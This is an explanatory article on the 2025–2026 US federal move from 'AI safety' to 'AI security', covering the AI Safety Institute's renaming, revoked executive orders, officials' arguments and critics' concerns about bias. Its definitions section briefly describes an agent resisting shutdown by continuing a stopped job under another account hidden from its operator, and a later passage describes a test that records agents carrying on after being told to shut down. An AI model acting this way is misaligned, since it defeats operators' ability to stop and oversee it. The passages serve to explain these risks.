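# From AI safety to AI security in United States federal policy since 2025

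## Federal AI risk terms before 2025 and the order of the changes

In 2025 the United States government began to describe the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI) mainly as matters of national security. For the previous two years it had usually used the word "safety". In June 2025 the Commerce Department took "safety" out of the name of its AI testing office and told the office to concentrate on "demonstrable risks", such as those to cybersecurity and biosecurity and those from chemical weapons. In July the White House ordered the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency that houses the office and writes voluntary technical standards, to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change from its main guide to AI risk.

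Accounts differed from the start on how much the renaming changed. FedScoop's news report *Trump administration rebrands AI Safety Institute* said the office's primary role appeared "more or less the same." Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka (2025), in *Renaming the US AI Safety Institute Is About Priorities, Not Semantics*, saw a turn away from long-term risk and public accountability, toward speed and competition. Judging between these readings requires knowing what the older terms covered and which of the older documents a new president could cancel unilaterally.

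### The vocabulary of AI risk

Engineers distinguished safety from security long before AI. Safety means protection from unintended harm, and security means protection from deliberate harm. Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025), in *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, illustrate the difference with a message that Alice sends to Bob over a noisy line. Static may garble the message, so Alice attaches a checksum, a short number computed from the text. Bob recomputes it, and a mismatch shows him that the message changed on the way. If Eve intercepts the message and alters it on purpose, the checksum doesn't help, because she can compute a new one for her version. Alice then needs a code that depends on a secret key only she and Bob hold. Bob receives a wrong message in both cases, but the defense needed depends on whether someone altered it deliberately.

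Lin and colleagues apply this distinction to AI. They define AI safety as a system's ability to avoid causing unintended harm, despite uncertainty about its inputs, goals, training data or conditions of use. They define AI security as its ability to withstand intentional attacks on its data, algorithms or operations. A self-driving car that is safe in ordinary traffic is still insecure if a hacker can take over the steering remotely. Similarly, a medical system may be secure against data theft but unsafe because its biases lead to worse care for some patients.

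Policy documents also use several narrower terms. An *accident* is harm from a system that nobody attacked or meant to use for harm. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (Syed, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) gives an example involving an AI agent, a program built on a language model that carries out tasks by itself with tools such as email or a file system. The agent misreads an instruction and deletes files still in use, because they match the word "old".

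*Misuse* is harm that someone deliberately uses an AI system to cause. A person who asks a chatbot to write ransomware and then sends it to a hospital has misused the chatbot, even though the chatbot may have worked exactly as designed.

*Loss of control* means that an AI system acts against its operators' instructions or evades their oversight. For example, an agent told to stop a job might continue it under another account, where its operator cannot see it. This can happen without an attacker tampering with the agent or a user wanting it to happen. Lin and colleagues therefore classify such cases as safety problems, including the extreme case in which a system with superhuman abilities pursues the wrong objective and threatens human survival.

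*Structural risk* comes from the way many people and organizations use AI at once, and it can arise even when no system malfunctions and no one intends harm. For example, several developers may each cut weeks of testing for fear that a rival will release first, even though they would all prefer that everyone tested longer. An inspector examining any one product might find nothing wrong with its developer's intentions. NIST allowed for this kind of harm in its guide to AI risk, where it wrote that risks can emerge from how a system's technical features interact with its operators, other AI systems and the surrounding society.

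### Disagreement over the line between safety and security

People who study AI risk use these terms less neatly than the definitions suggest. The *International AI Safety Report* of 2025, by an international panel of experts, treats malicious use as a safety issue, and its chapters on the subject cover cyberattacks and disinformation. Lin and colleagues, who would prefer a narrower use of the term, quote the report's definition of safety, which includes preventing AI from "being used for nefarious purposes". The report defines security more narrowly, as resilience to technical interference such as a cyberattack or a leak of the model's source code. Under the report's definitions, a terrorist getting weapons advice from a chatbot is a safety problem, while a spy stealing the chatbot's code is a security problem.

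Lin and colleagues sort risks by intention and would move most of the terrorist's case to security. But their definition of security fits the case poorly, because it concerns attacks on an AI system, and a terrorist who simply asks a model a question and gets an answer has not attacked it. The definition fits better if he first has to trick the model into answering, which is the example they use. They concede that misuse often lies where safety and security meet.

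*Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (Chang, Saade and colleagues, 2025), from the network equipment company Cisco, defines AI security as protecting the AI system itself from unauthorized use, tampering and attacks that put it out of service. Safety concerns whether the system behaves ethically, reliably, fairly, transparently and in line with human values. The report's safety scheme lists 25 categories of harmful content and covers both user inputs and system outputs. Hateful text therefore counts as a safety matter even when a malicious user worked hard to extract it.

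Syed and colleagues use categories that match neither scheme. When an agent runs code that an attacker has planted, they classify the failure under safety, as unsafe use of a tool, while Lin and colleagues would call it a clear security failure. Syed and colleagues put the deleted files under alignment, their category for systems that pursue something other than what people wanted.

Some of this is only labeling, which a research team can handle by stating its definition. Labels have more effect in government, because an office's name and written mission guide what its staff spend time on. The Commerce Department's 2025 examples (cybersecurity, biosecurity, chemical weapons) are mostly cases of misuse. The international panel would class them as safety risks and the department classes them as security risks, so a change of word does not by itself show that a risk has been dropped. The harms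 most at risk of being dropped are those without an adversary, such as accidents, bias and structural risk. Loss of control is also one of these if officials read "security" strictly, which they do not always do.

### The federal framework, order and institute

Three federal initiatives from 2023 set the vocabulary that the second Trump administration inherited. The oldest is NIST's AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF), which Congress called for in the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020. NIST released version 1.0 in January 2023 after 18 months of work that included three workshops and public comment on a concept paper and two drafts. The framework is voluntary and open to organizations in any sector that build or use AI. Nextgov's *NIST Debuts Long-Anticipated AI Risk Management Framework* (2023) reported that organizations are neither rewarded for adopting it nor penalized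 for declining. Representatives Zoe Lofgren, a Democrat, and Frank Lucas, a Republican, both sent congratulations on the release.

NIST built the framework around four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. Suppose a hospital wants to buy software that ranks emergency patients by urgency. Under *govern*, the hospital decides who is accountable for the software and who may switch it off. Under *map*, staff write down what the software is for, whom it affects and where it is likely to fail. Under *measure*, they test it, perhaps on the records of past patients, and look for errors that fall more heavily on one group than another. NIST warns that a metric may reflect the institution that devised it more than the harm. Under *manage*, the hospital puts money and staff time into the worst problems and keeps monitoring the software once it is in use. Govern applies at every stage, while an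 organization can apply the other functions to one system at a time.

The framework also lists seven traits of a trustworthy AI system. NIST wants such a system to give valid, reliable results and to be safe. It should also be "secure and resilient", which means that it withstands attacks and recovers from failures. Somebody should be accountable for it and open about how it works, and people should be able to explain and interpret its output. Finally, it should protect privacy and be fair, which includes limiting harmful biases. Safety is thus only one of the traits, listed separately from security and fairness. By the end of the same year, the word "safe" had a much more prominent place in federal policy.

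President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, "Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence", on October 30, 2023. The order set tasks and deadlines for agencies across the government on subjects including weapons, cyberattacks, discrimination, jobs, privacy, competition and the government's own use of AI. Most of these tasks bound only officials. The main exception used the Defense Production Act of 1950 to make companies report to the Commerce Department on their training and testing of the most powerful general-purpose models, which the order called "dual-use foundation models". Biden also told NIST to write a companion to the AI RMF for generative AI, which produces text, images or code. NIST published it in July 2024 as the Generative AI Profile.

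Officials soon began to use the phrase "safe, secure, and trustworthy" routinely. Gina Raimondo, then Secretary of Commerce, used it in 2024 when NIST announced a $6 million award to Carnegie Mellon University for research on testing AI. The phrase was useful to the administration because officials could use it without deciding whether a given harm was a safety problem or a security problem. In documents from this period, the phrase alone seldom shows which kind of risk an official had in mind.

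The Commerce Department set up the AI Safety Institute within NIST in November 2023 to carry out part of the order. Carvão and colleagues quote its two founding premises, that "beneficial AI depends on AI safety" and that "AI safety depends on science". The second premise meant that nobody can tell whether AI is safe without sound methods of measurement, so the institute's first tasks were to develop standard metrics for the most advanced models, improve the science of testing them and work with other countries on reducing risks. It also brought companies and researchers together in a consortium, according to Investing News Network's *Trump Admin Strips "Safety" from AI Oversight Institute in Move to Rebrand*. The institute could not license a model or block its release, and it needed the developer's consent to test a model before release. OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements giving it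 such access in August 2024.

### What the revocation of Executive Order 14110 undid

Ballotpedia's *Executive Order* explains that an executive order is a president's directive to executive branch officials to take or stop some action. A later president can revoke it by signing another, without congressional approval. Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on January 20, 2025, the day he took office.

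After the withdrawal of Biden's executive order on AI, agencies no longer had to finish the tasks it had set them, and the Commerce Department no longer had a presidential order to collect reports from developers. Measures that had a separate basis stayed in place until someone with the authority to remove them did so.

Only Congress can repeal a statute, and both the Defense Production Act and the 2020 act behind the AI RMF remained law. Executive orders usually end with a section that acknowledges this limit. Counsel Stack's *15 U.S.C. · Chapter 119* reprints a typical one in the notes to the federal code on AI. It provides that nothing in the order impairs an agency's legal authority, and that officials must carry out the order consistently with applicable law. NIST's power to publish voluntary standards did not end with Biden's order because it had never come from that order.

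Published guidance does not lapse either. The AI RMF was nine months older than the order, so the revocation did not affect its status. The Generative AI Profile is less clear-cut because NIST wrote it on Biden's instruction, but NIST had finished it and issued it under its own name by January 2025, and it also stayed available. To change the text of the AI RMF, the White House had to ask NIST for a revision, as it did in July 2025. The 2023 version was still on NIST's website in 2026, under a notice that a revision was in progress.

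Signed agreements are governed by their own terms. In 2026 the testing office announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. CDO Magazine's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation Expands Partnerships With Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports that these built on earlier partnerships, which the parties had renegotiated to fit the Commerce Secretary's directives. This suggests, but does not prove, that the earlier agreements survived the revocation.

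Trump's next step is evidence that revoking an executive order does not automatically undo what agencies did under it. On January 23 he signed Executive Order 14179, published in the Federal Register as *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025). He told officials to review what agencies had done under Biden's order and to suspend, revise or rescind whatever conflicted with the new policy. There would have been nothing to review if the revocation of Biden's order three days earlier had automatically undone those actions.

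Legal survival offers only modest protection, because an agency can stop using a document that is still in force, or keep an office and give it other work. The AI Safety Institute was especially easy to change because Congress had passed no law that created it or fixed its duties. The Commerce Secretary could rename it and rewrite its mission on his own authority, and he did both in June 2025.

### The sequence from January 2025 to October 2026

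Later official accounts blur the two January orders. In the White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a December order, Trump wrote that he had revoked his predecessor's policy "pursuant to" Executive Order 14179, but he signed that order on January 23, three days after the revocation. Besides the review, Executive Order 14179 called for a national plan within 180 days, which led to the AI Action Plan of July 2025. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Unveils the Genesis Mission* (2025), a November fact sheet, counts nearly a hundred federal actions in the plan.

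Federal documents continued to use "security" in their titles. On June 2, 2026, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, "Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security". It directed agencies to harden federal infrastructure against risks that AI makes possible and to work with companies on AI security, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

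Trump then dropped the word "artificial" as well. In Executive Order 14434, the White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), he told agencies to write "Super Intelligence" and "SI" in place of "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI". A week earlier, he had complained to the United Nations that "artificial" makes the technology "sound fake", according to MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’*. Researchers normally use "superintelligence" for a system far more capable than any human, but the order does not use the term in that sense. For now, SI covers exactly the technologies that the statutory definition of AI covers.

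The limits on revocation apply to this order too. The law firm Arnold & Porter points out in *What's In A Name?* (2026) that the order changes no statute, that only Congress can alter the legal definition, and that agencies need not rewrite past regulations, contracts or grants. The president's science adviser has 60 days to propose a new definition for Congress to consider. Federal websites changed quickly. NIST's general page on AI, *Super intelligence* (2017), had its new title by September 30, 2026, the day after the signing. Where a federal page now says "SI systems", it means the same as "AI systems".

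The testing office took its third name at about the same time. NIST's page *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* does not date the change, but the name was in use by October 12, when it appeared in CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*.

The main events, in order:

- **January 20, 2025:** President Trump revokes Executive Order 14110.
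- **January 23, 2025:** Trump signs Executive Order 14179, which calls for a review of actions taken under Biden's order and for a national AI plan.
- **June 3, 2025:** Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renames the AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).
- **July 23, 2025:** The White House publishes the AI Action Plan.
- **September 29, 2026:** Trump signs Executive Order 14434, which replaces "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in federal usage.
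- **By October 12, 2026:** CAISI becomes the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

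## The government's case for replacing safety with security

Officials made the case for the change piecemeal between January 2025 and January 2026, in an executive order, a speech, a press statement, a policy plan and testimony to Congress. They argued that governments and companies had used "safety" as a cover for controlling speech, that vague risks invite regulation that slows American firms, and that a technical agency should stick to what it can measure. These arguments don't depend on one another, and the evidence for them varies considerably.

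None of these officials argued that AI is harmless. Even Vice President JD Vance, the bluntest of them, told an international summit in Paris that safety concerns did not all "go out the window", but that "focus matters", according to the transcript in Roll Call's *Remarks* (2025).

### Safety as a cover for controlling speech

Trump raised the issue of speech in his first week, when he wrote in the opening section of Executive Order 14179 that AI systems must be "free from ideological bias or engineered social agendas". He did not explain what counts as ideological bias, as Government Technology noted that week. He also called certain existing policies barriers to innovation. The order made it national policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" to promote human flourishing, economic competitiveness and national security. The word "safe" appears once in the Federal Register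 text, in the title of the Biden order that Trump had revoked.

Vance opened his speech at the Paris AI summit on February 11, 2025, by saying that he had come to talk about "AI opportunity" rather than safety, which had been the focus of the earlier summits in Britain and South Korea. He criticized the European Union's Digital Services Act, a law on online platforms, for making companies police "so-called misinformation". He said that governments may protect a child from a predator online, but that stopping an adult from reading an opinion officials consider false is a different matter. He also mocked image generators that had depicted George Washington as black and American soldiers of the First World War as women. He promised that American AI would never restrict citizens' right to free speech.

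A safety guideline might come to control speech. Suppose a federal agency lists misinformation among the risks of AI. A developer that wants to look responsible then has to test its chatbot for misinformation, which requires a list of false claims. On disputed medical or electoral questions, that list will reflect the politics and mistakes of whoever writes it. The developer trains the model until it passes the test, and everyone who asks the chatbot about those questions gets the approved answer. People who object have no ban to challenge in court, because no legislature has passed one.

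In the AI Action Plan, which AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) reproduces, the White House predicted that AI would deeply affect how Americans teach their children, work and follow the media. An error or slant in one widely used model could therefore reach a very large number of people at once, which makes it a more serious concern than the same flaw on a single website. The plan's section on free speech contains the instruction to remove misinformation and two other topics from the AI RMF.

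Officials offered little evidence that American AI safety policy had been used to suppress opinions. Vance's examples were a European law and some image generators, and he did not name a federal agency that had used AI safety guidance this way. The AI RMF is also voluntary. This does not refute the argument, because informal pressure can work without penalties, but without an American example the argument depends on how officials might use such guidance.

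The administration's own objection also applies to its remedy. The Action Plan recommends that federal agencies buy large language models only from developers whose systems are "objective and free from top-down ideological bias". Someone in government must then decide which answers are objective. The administration can reply that a customer may choose what to buy, and that a purchasing rule leaves other customers free to use any model they like. That distinction is real, but a developer that wants federal contracts may find it easier to change its model for all customers than to maintain two versions.

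### Vague risks and the cost of rules

Vance's second complaint was that too much regulation "could kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off". He compared AI with the steam engine and Bessemer steel, and argued that a new industrial revolution would not come if rules deterred innovators from taking risks. "The AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety", he said, but by building power plants and chip factories.

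Vance argued that large companies can afford to comply with regulation more easily than small ones. He cited the GDPR, the European Union's privacy law, under which he said small firms face endless legal costs or the risk of huge fines, and some block European users to avoid both. If a rule cost every developer $2 million a year in lawyers and paperwork, a company with $20 billion in revenue would hardly notice, while a startup with ten employees might close. Vance asked why established companies so often demand safety regulation, and whether it would benefit the public or only those companies.

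Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, applied the same reasoning to state laws. He told a House subcommittee on January 14, 2026, that "deep-pocketed" technology companies cope best with 50 different sets of AI rules (Lima-Strong, 2026, *Transcript*).

Vague rules cost developers more. A developer told to prevent "AI harms" can't tell when it has done enough, so it either keeps paying for tests and legal advice or doesn't release the product. It can tell when it has complied with a rule against shipping software with a known flaw. But security rules can be just as vague, so this argument for them depends on officials naming particular threats and saying how they will test for them.

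The Action Plan opens its case against regulation in similar terms. The White House wrote that American companies must be "unencumbered by bureaucratic red tape" and that Biden's order had "foreshadowed an onerous regulatory regime". "Foreshadowed" is accurate, because most of the order's tasks bound only federal officials. The White House was objecting mainly to rules it expected to come later. It proposed asking businesses which federal rules hindered AI, repealing those that did so unnecessarily, and reviewing the Federal Trade Commission investigations begun under Biden. It also wanted to steer federal AI money away from states with burdensome AI laws, while leaving states free to pass "prudent" ones.

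Kratsios made this case more precisely at the hearing. He said the Food and Drug Administration should keep regulating medical diagnostics that use AI, and the Federal Aviation Administration should keep regulating drones. He objected to a single law for every use, and cited the European Union's AI Act as the mistake to avoid. This is a better argument than a general complaint about red tape, because a regulator that knows a product also knows how it can fail. The argument works less well for a general-purpose chatbot that can discuss a diagnosis, write code and explain a chemical reaction in one conversation, since no single regulator covers all of that.

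Kratsios also preferred punishing misuse to restricting the technology. When Representative Zoe Lofgren, a Democrat, pressed him on sexual images that the chatbot Grok had made of real people without their consent, he replied that misuse "requires accountability" and not blanket restrictions. He cited the Take It Down Act, a law against publishing such images, which Trump signed in May 2025. Punishment is a weaker response to a chemical attack or an epidemic, because penalizing the attacker does not undo the deaths. Kratsios did not make this argument, but it would give a government that dislikes AI regulation a principled reason to keep testing whether models can help with weapons.

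Foreign competition turns the economic argument into a security argument. Kratsios told the subcommittee that the United States had a comfortable lead over its closest competitors in 2020 and that the gap had begun to close significantly by 2024, but he gave no measurements. In Paris, Vance said that authoritarian governments had stolen AI and used it for surveillance, propaganda and military intelligence, and he promised to protect American AI and chips from theft and misuse. If such a government might overtake the United States, every month an American company spends on unnecessary compliance harms national security as well as business.

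Vance ended with a story about holding a saber that had belonged to the Marquis de Lafayette. He said such weapons were dangerous in the wrong hands and "incredible tools for liberty and prosperity" in the right ones, and compared them with AI. The comparison explains much of the preference for "security", because if a technology's danger depends on who holds it, the government's job is to keep it from enemies and let everyone else use it. But unlike a saber, an AI agent can act in ways its owner never asked for, such as deleting files or sending messages.

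Business groups and free-market advocates welcomed the speech. Richards (2025), a policy director at the US Chamber of Commerce, called it a "much-needed paradigm shift" away from treating AI as inherently a safety issue. In *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda*, the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, praised the speech as a rejection of regulation based on the precautionary principle, the idea that governments should restrict a risky activity until there is good evidence that it is safe. R Street favors "permissionless innovation", which puts the burden of proof on those who want to restrict an activity.

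Vance's warning about established companies applies to the renaming too. In its March 2025 suggestions to the White House for the Action Plan, OpenAI asked for "freedom to innovate" and proposed "reimagining" the AI Safety Institute as a "front door" through which companies could deal with the whole federal government, according to Carvao in *From safety to secure innovation*. Three months later, the Commerce Department made the renamed center industry's "primary point of contact" for testing. OpenAI's request shows that a large incumbent can also ask for fewer rules. The department's decision doesn't show that OpenAI got a favor, because small developers may benefit from a single contact too.

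Renaming the AI Safety Institute removed no red tape, because the institute had never had regulatory power. The economic argument applies to the institute only if an agency's vocabulary can spread. For example, a state legislature or a court might adopt a federal definition of AI safety and attach penalties to it. That is plausible, but it is a weaker reason for urgency than an actual regulatory burden would be.

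### What a measurement agency should measure

Kratsios made the third argument to an audience of technology companies on July 24, 2025, the day after the White House published the Action Plan. He said the Biden administration had "hijacked" NIST and turned it into "a safety model evaluation agency". He complained in particular about "x-risk evals", which test for existential risk, the possibility that AI could destroy humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. He wanted NIST to go "back to basics", meaning technical standards and metrology, the science of measurement. According to FedScoop's *Kratsios*, he said industry could run "all the evals that they ever imagined" once NIST had set good standards.

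He developed the point in his January testimony, where he criticized an "unfortunate overemphasis on the evaluation of a small handful of frontier models", the most advanced general-purpose systems. He expected most businesses to use smaller models adapted to their own work with data that the big models had not been trained on. A hospital that adapts a model to read its X-rays can't learn much from a federal test of the original. It needs a reliable method for testing its own version that specifies how many images to use, how to choose them, and how to tell a real improvement from chance. NIST can develop such a method once for thousands of hospitals, banks and farms to use.

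Kratsios also told the subcommittee why he thought the disputed topics did not belong in this work. Roll Call's *White House holds back on national AI framework specifics* (2026) quotes him as saying that "inserting political rhetoric into their work" corrupts NIST's wider scientific effort. He worried that people would lose trust in NIST. People who disagree about politics can use the same kilogram because nobody thinks its definition favors a party. If many Americans come to believe that NIST takes sides on misinformation, they may also doubt its figures on whether a model can break into a power company's network.

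This is the most persuasive of the three arguments, because it doesn't require anyone to have acted in bad faith. But it doesn't separate security from safety well. Testers can easily measure how often a hiring model rejects women or a medical model gives a wrong dose. They have much more trouble measuring the chance that a terrorist with a chatbot would succeed in making a pathogen. An agency that measured only what is easiest to measure would do a lot of work on bias and accidents.

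Kratsios and the Commerce Department also wanted somewhat different things from the center. Kratsios emphasized methods that others could use, while Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had told the center a month earlier to lead evaluations of dangerous capabilities itself. Those capabilities tend to appear first in the frontier models that Kratsios thought received too much attention. Representative Jay Obernolte, the Republican who chaired the hearing, told Kratsios that the old institute and the new center did much of the same work, and asked whether Congress should write the center into law. Kratsios called the center very important and again stressed the need for standards.

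The White House also remained concerned with safety in the traditional engineering sense, which covers unintended failures. The Action Plan stated that technologists often cannot explain why a model produced a particular output, and that this makes advanced AI hard to use in defense "or other applications where lives are at stake". It recommended a research program on the problem, led by the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency, the military's office for advanced technology. The stated reason for the research was that the military could then make better use of AI.

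### The six tasks in the Lutnick statement

Lutnick turned these arguments into instructions on June 3, 2025. U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* assigns the center six tasks:

1. Develop guidelines for measuring and improving the security of AI systems with the rest of NIST, and help industry write voluntary standards. This is security work, and the closest to what Kratsios wanted.
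2. Sign voluntary agreements with developers and evaluators, and lead unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may endanger national security, with a focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". This is security testing in the plainest sense.
3. Assess the capabilities of American and adversary AI systems, the adoption of foreign systems, and the state of international AI competition. This concerns competition. A Chinese model that writes excellent legal briefs matters here even if it endangers nobody.
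4. Look for security vulnerabilities and "malign foreign influence" in adversaries' AI systems, including backdoors, which are hidden ways for an outsider to get in or to trigger behavior the user doesn't expect. This is also security testing, aimed at foreign products.
5. Develop evaluation methods and run evaluations with other parts of the government, among them the Defense, Energy and Homeland Security departments and the intelligence agencies. This is security work too, judging by the choice of partners.
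6. Represent American interests abroad against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments", and help to ensure "US dominance of international AI standards". This is diplomacy in the service of competition.

Four of the six tasks are mainly about security, one is about competition and one is about diplomacy. None explicitly covers accidents, discrimination or fraud against ordinary users, although standards for secure systems might prevent some fraud. The word "safety" appears only in the institute's old name.

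The change was one of substance as well as emphasis. The continuity FedScoop saw is in the testing, the agreements with companies and the coordination with other agencies. But Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* reports that Elizabeth Kelly, the institute's first director, described a focus on watermarking in March 2024. Watermarking marks AI-generated content so that people can distinguish it from authentic content, and Lutnick's list does not include it. The international work also changed direction. The institute had talked with allied governments about fair conditions for companies operating across borders, while the center was to argue against those governments' rules when they burdened American products.

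That diplomatic task is hard to reconcile with the argument from measurement. A laboratory's results persuade people partly because the laboratory has no stake in them. If the center tells a foreign government that an American model is secure while under orders to oppose that government's regulation of American models, officials there have a reason to discount the result. Kratsios wanted to "depoliticize" NIST, but the Commerce Department's instructions removed one kind of politics from the center and added advocacy for American companies.

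### What "demonstrable" could mean

The government's case depends heavily on Lutnick's instruction to concentrate on "demonstrable risks", which is meant to separate real dangers from speculation. The department did not define the phrase, and "demonstrable" has at least three reasonable readings. The three examples follow the words "such as", so other risks could also qualify, depending on which reading applies.

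On the narrowest reading of "demonstrable", a risk counts only if the harm has already happened. That would include cyberattacks in which criminals used AI, the Grok images, which Lofgren said numbered in the thousands, and any documented case of someone losing a job because of a biased model. But it would exclude an epidemic planned with a chatbot's help until people began to fall ill. Lutnick is very unlikely to have meant this, because the department named biosecurity as an example, and the purpose of biosecurity testing is to prevent the first such attack.

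A second possibility is that a tester can reproduce the dangerous behavior on demand. For cybersecurity, a tester can build a copy of a company's network with known weaknesses, ask the model to break in, and count how often it succeeds in a hundred attempts. For biology, a tester can give laboratory problems to two groups of novices, one with the model and one without, and compare their results. Another team can repeat either test. This reading fits the department's wording best, because it refers to evaluating "capabilities". It also fits Kratsios's case for metrology.

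A reproducible test can show that a model has a capability, but estimating the resulting risk still requires judgment. To make a weapon, novices who solve more laboratory problems with a model's help would also need materials, equipment and enough time to work undetected. Reproducible tests can also cover more risks than the department's examples suggest. A tester can send a hiring model the same résumé under a man's name and a woman's name and count the rejections. Another can put an agent in a simulated office, tell it to shut down, and record how often it carries on, which is a small test for loss of control. A reproducibility requirement would mainly exclude structural risks, such as developers cutting short their testing to keep up with rivals, because no test of a single model can reproduce them.

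The loosest reading requires only a plausible mechanism, meaning a chain of steps from the AI system to the harm with some evidence for each step, even if nobody has seen the whole chain. Governments plan for nuclear accidents and new diseases this way. This reading would cover biological and chemical weapons as well as structural risk. But it would also admit many arguments for existential risk, including some behind the "x-risk evals" that Kratsios wanted NIST to drop, because people who make those arguments usually describe a mechanism. Their opponents would have to dispute individual steps and could not dismiss the subject as speculative.

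If by "demonstrable" the department meant that a risk should be reproducible in a test, its focus makes sense and gives engineers a definite task. But bias can be reproduced in a test too, so the restriction to national security, not the word "demonstrable", explains why bias is missing from the center's tasks. Officials who defend the list therefore need a separate argument that a federal testing center should leave ordinary harms to others. Kratsios's case for regulation by sector is the closest they came to offering one.

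### Censorship "under the guise of national security"

The best-known sentence of Lutnick's statement complains about the misuse of "national security", though "safety" would have matched the rest of the administration's case better. "For far too long", he said, "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security." Innovators would "no longer be limited by these standards". In the next sentence he promised that the center would make sure commercial AI systems "remain secure to our national security standards". He therefore presented national security as both the pretext for past censorship and regulation and the basis of the new policy.

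Paulo Carvao, writing the next day, called the language "somewhat contradictory", because the center was to hold innovators to national security standards while not limiting them by those standards. He thought the change might be a positive step for standards and for cooperation with industry, and he wanted Congress to fund the center permanently and to write its mission into law after hearing from a wider range of people. But he questioned "whether security will be enough for a safe future", because he saw security as covering technical and operational matters, while safety can extend to the effects of AI on society.

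Read most charitably, Lutnick was distinguishing pretended national security standards from genuine ones, which would make his two sentences consistent. Biden's reporting requirement for developers rested on a national defense law, the Defense Production Act. Someone who considered those reports ordinary business regulation could fairly say Biden had imposed them under the guise of national security. "These standards" would then mean the pretended ones, and "our national security standards" would mean genuine ones, such as tests for help with chemical weapons. But Lutnick did not mention the Defense Production Act, and it would explain only half of his complaint, since a duty to report test results to the government is not what people usually mean by censorship.

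The charitable reading also needs a way to tell genuine security claims from pretended ones. The administration argued that officials could stretch the word "safety" to cover opinions they disliked, but they can stretch "security" the same way. Lutnick's list includes "malign foreign influence", and the center has to judge political content to look for that in a chatbot's answers. The statement's only check on this is its requirement that a risk be demonstrable, a term the department did not define.

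## The case that harms to individuals and society were left out

Critics of the new vocabulary point to people whom AI systems have already harmed. If police arrest a man because software matched his face to someone else's, he has been harmed even though no terrorist or foreign spy was involved, and none of the six tasks Lutnick gave the center clearly covers his case. Since early 2025, civil rights lawyers, consumer advocates and academics have made versions of this objection about discrimination in hiring, lending and policing, as well as false information, lost privacy and the environmental harm from data centers.

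Carvao treated the wording as evidence, writing in July 2025 that in governing AI "language is never neutral" because the way people describe an institution reflects what they think it is for. An employee of a safety institute can justify testing tenant-screening software by saying that it might harm tenants, but at a center for standards and innovation the same employee has to explain how the test would help industry or national security. However, an office can continue its old work under a new name, so the case for a change of priorities rests more on Lutnick's list of tasks than on the name.

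Britain made a similar change more openly. When it turned its AI Safety Institute into the AI Security Institute in February 2025, it said the institute would no longer focus on bias or AI-driven disinformation (Fortune, 2025). *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), a study of AI governance bodies, adds that the narrower scope gave affected people less opportunity to contest decisions. For example, someone rejected by a hiring program has little reason to ask an institute to look into such programs if it has ruled out work on bias. The Commerce Department announced no such exclusion in June 2025, so American critics had to infer it from what Lutnick left off his list.

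Some critics want Congress to act instead. The Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, a legal advocacy group, supports the Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act, a bill from two Democrats, Representative Yvette Clarke and Senator Edward Markey. According to the law firm Steptoe, the bill would protect people from bias and discrimination by AI systems. Dozens of labor, consumer, civil rights and environmental groups also signed a "People's AI Action Plan" in July 2025 in response to the White House's plan. They objected to lobbyists for technology and oil companies writing the rules at the expense of workers and families.

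### Harms that had already happened

The evidence is strongest for policing. Detroit police arrested Robert Williams in January 2020 after facial recognition software wrongly matched his driver's license photo to a shoplifter on a store's video. The American Civil Liberties Union represented him in a lawsuit, which the city settled in 2024. A month before his arrest, NIST had published test results for 189 facial recognition algorithms. In one-to-one matching, which checks whether two photos show the same person, many algorithms produced false matches 10 to 100 times more often for Asian and African American faces than for white ones.

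NIST did that work on demographic bias during Trump's first term, before the Biden administration, which Kratsios later accused of having "hijacked" the agency. The study was also the kind of metrology Kratsios wanted, since it used a common set of images, a defined error rate and a method that other laboratories could repeat.

In 2023, the tutoring company iTutorGroup agreed to pay $365,000 to settle a hiring discrimination case brought by the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal job discrimination law. The EEOC alleged that the company had programmed its application software to reject women aged 55 or over and men aged 60 or over. The software was simple, and the alleged discrimination was deliberate.

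A lending case from July 2025 is closer to what critics fear from AI. Massachusetts Attorney General Andrea Campbell announced a $2.5 million settlement with Earnest Operations, a student lender that used AI models to decide on loans. She alleged that one input, the average default rate at an applicant's college, disadvantaged Black and Hispanic applicants. A lender can choose such an input because it predicts repayment, without intending to treat any racial group worse.

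These cases are the critics' best answer to the phrase "demonstrable risks". Face recognition qualifies whether the phrase requires actual harm or only a repeatable test. Criminals have already used AI in real cyberattacks, but the evidence on biological and chemical weapons comes mostly from tests and expert judgment, with far less from actual attacks. The amount of evidence alone therefore cannot explain why the department named those weapons and omitted discrimination.

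The department's defenders would do better to argue from severity. If an attack could kill 100,000 people and has a one-in-a-thousand chance of happening each year, the expected loss is 100 deaths a year, and a testing office may reasonably put that ahead of biased loan decisions. But the one-in-a-thousand figure would be an estimate that nobody had demonstrated. Officials who relied on it would be reasoning much like people who worry about existential risk, which Kratsios wanted NIST to stop testing for.

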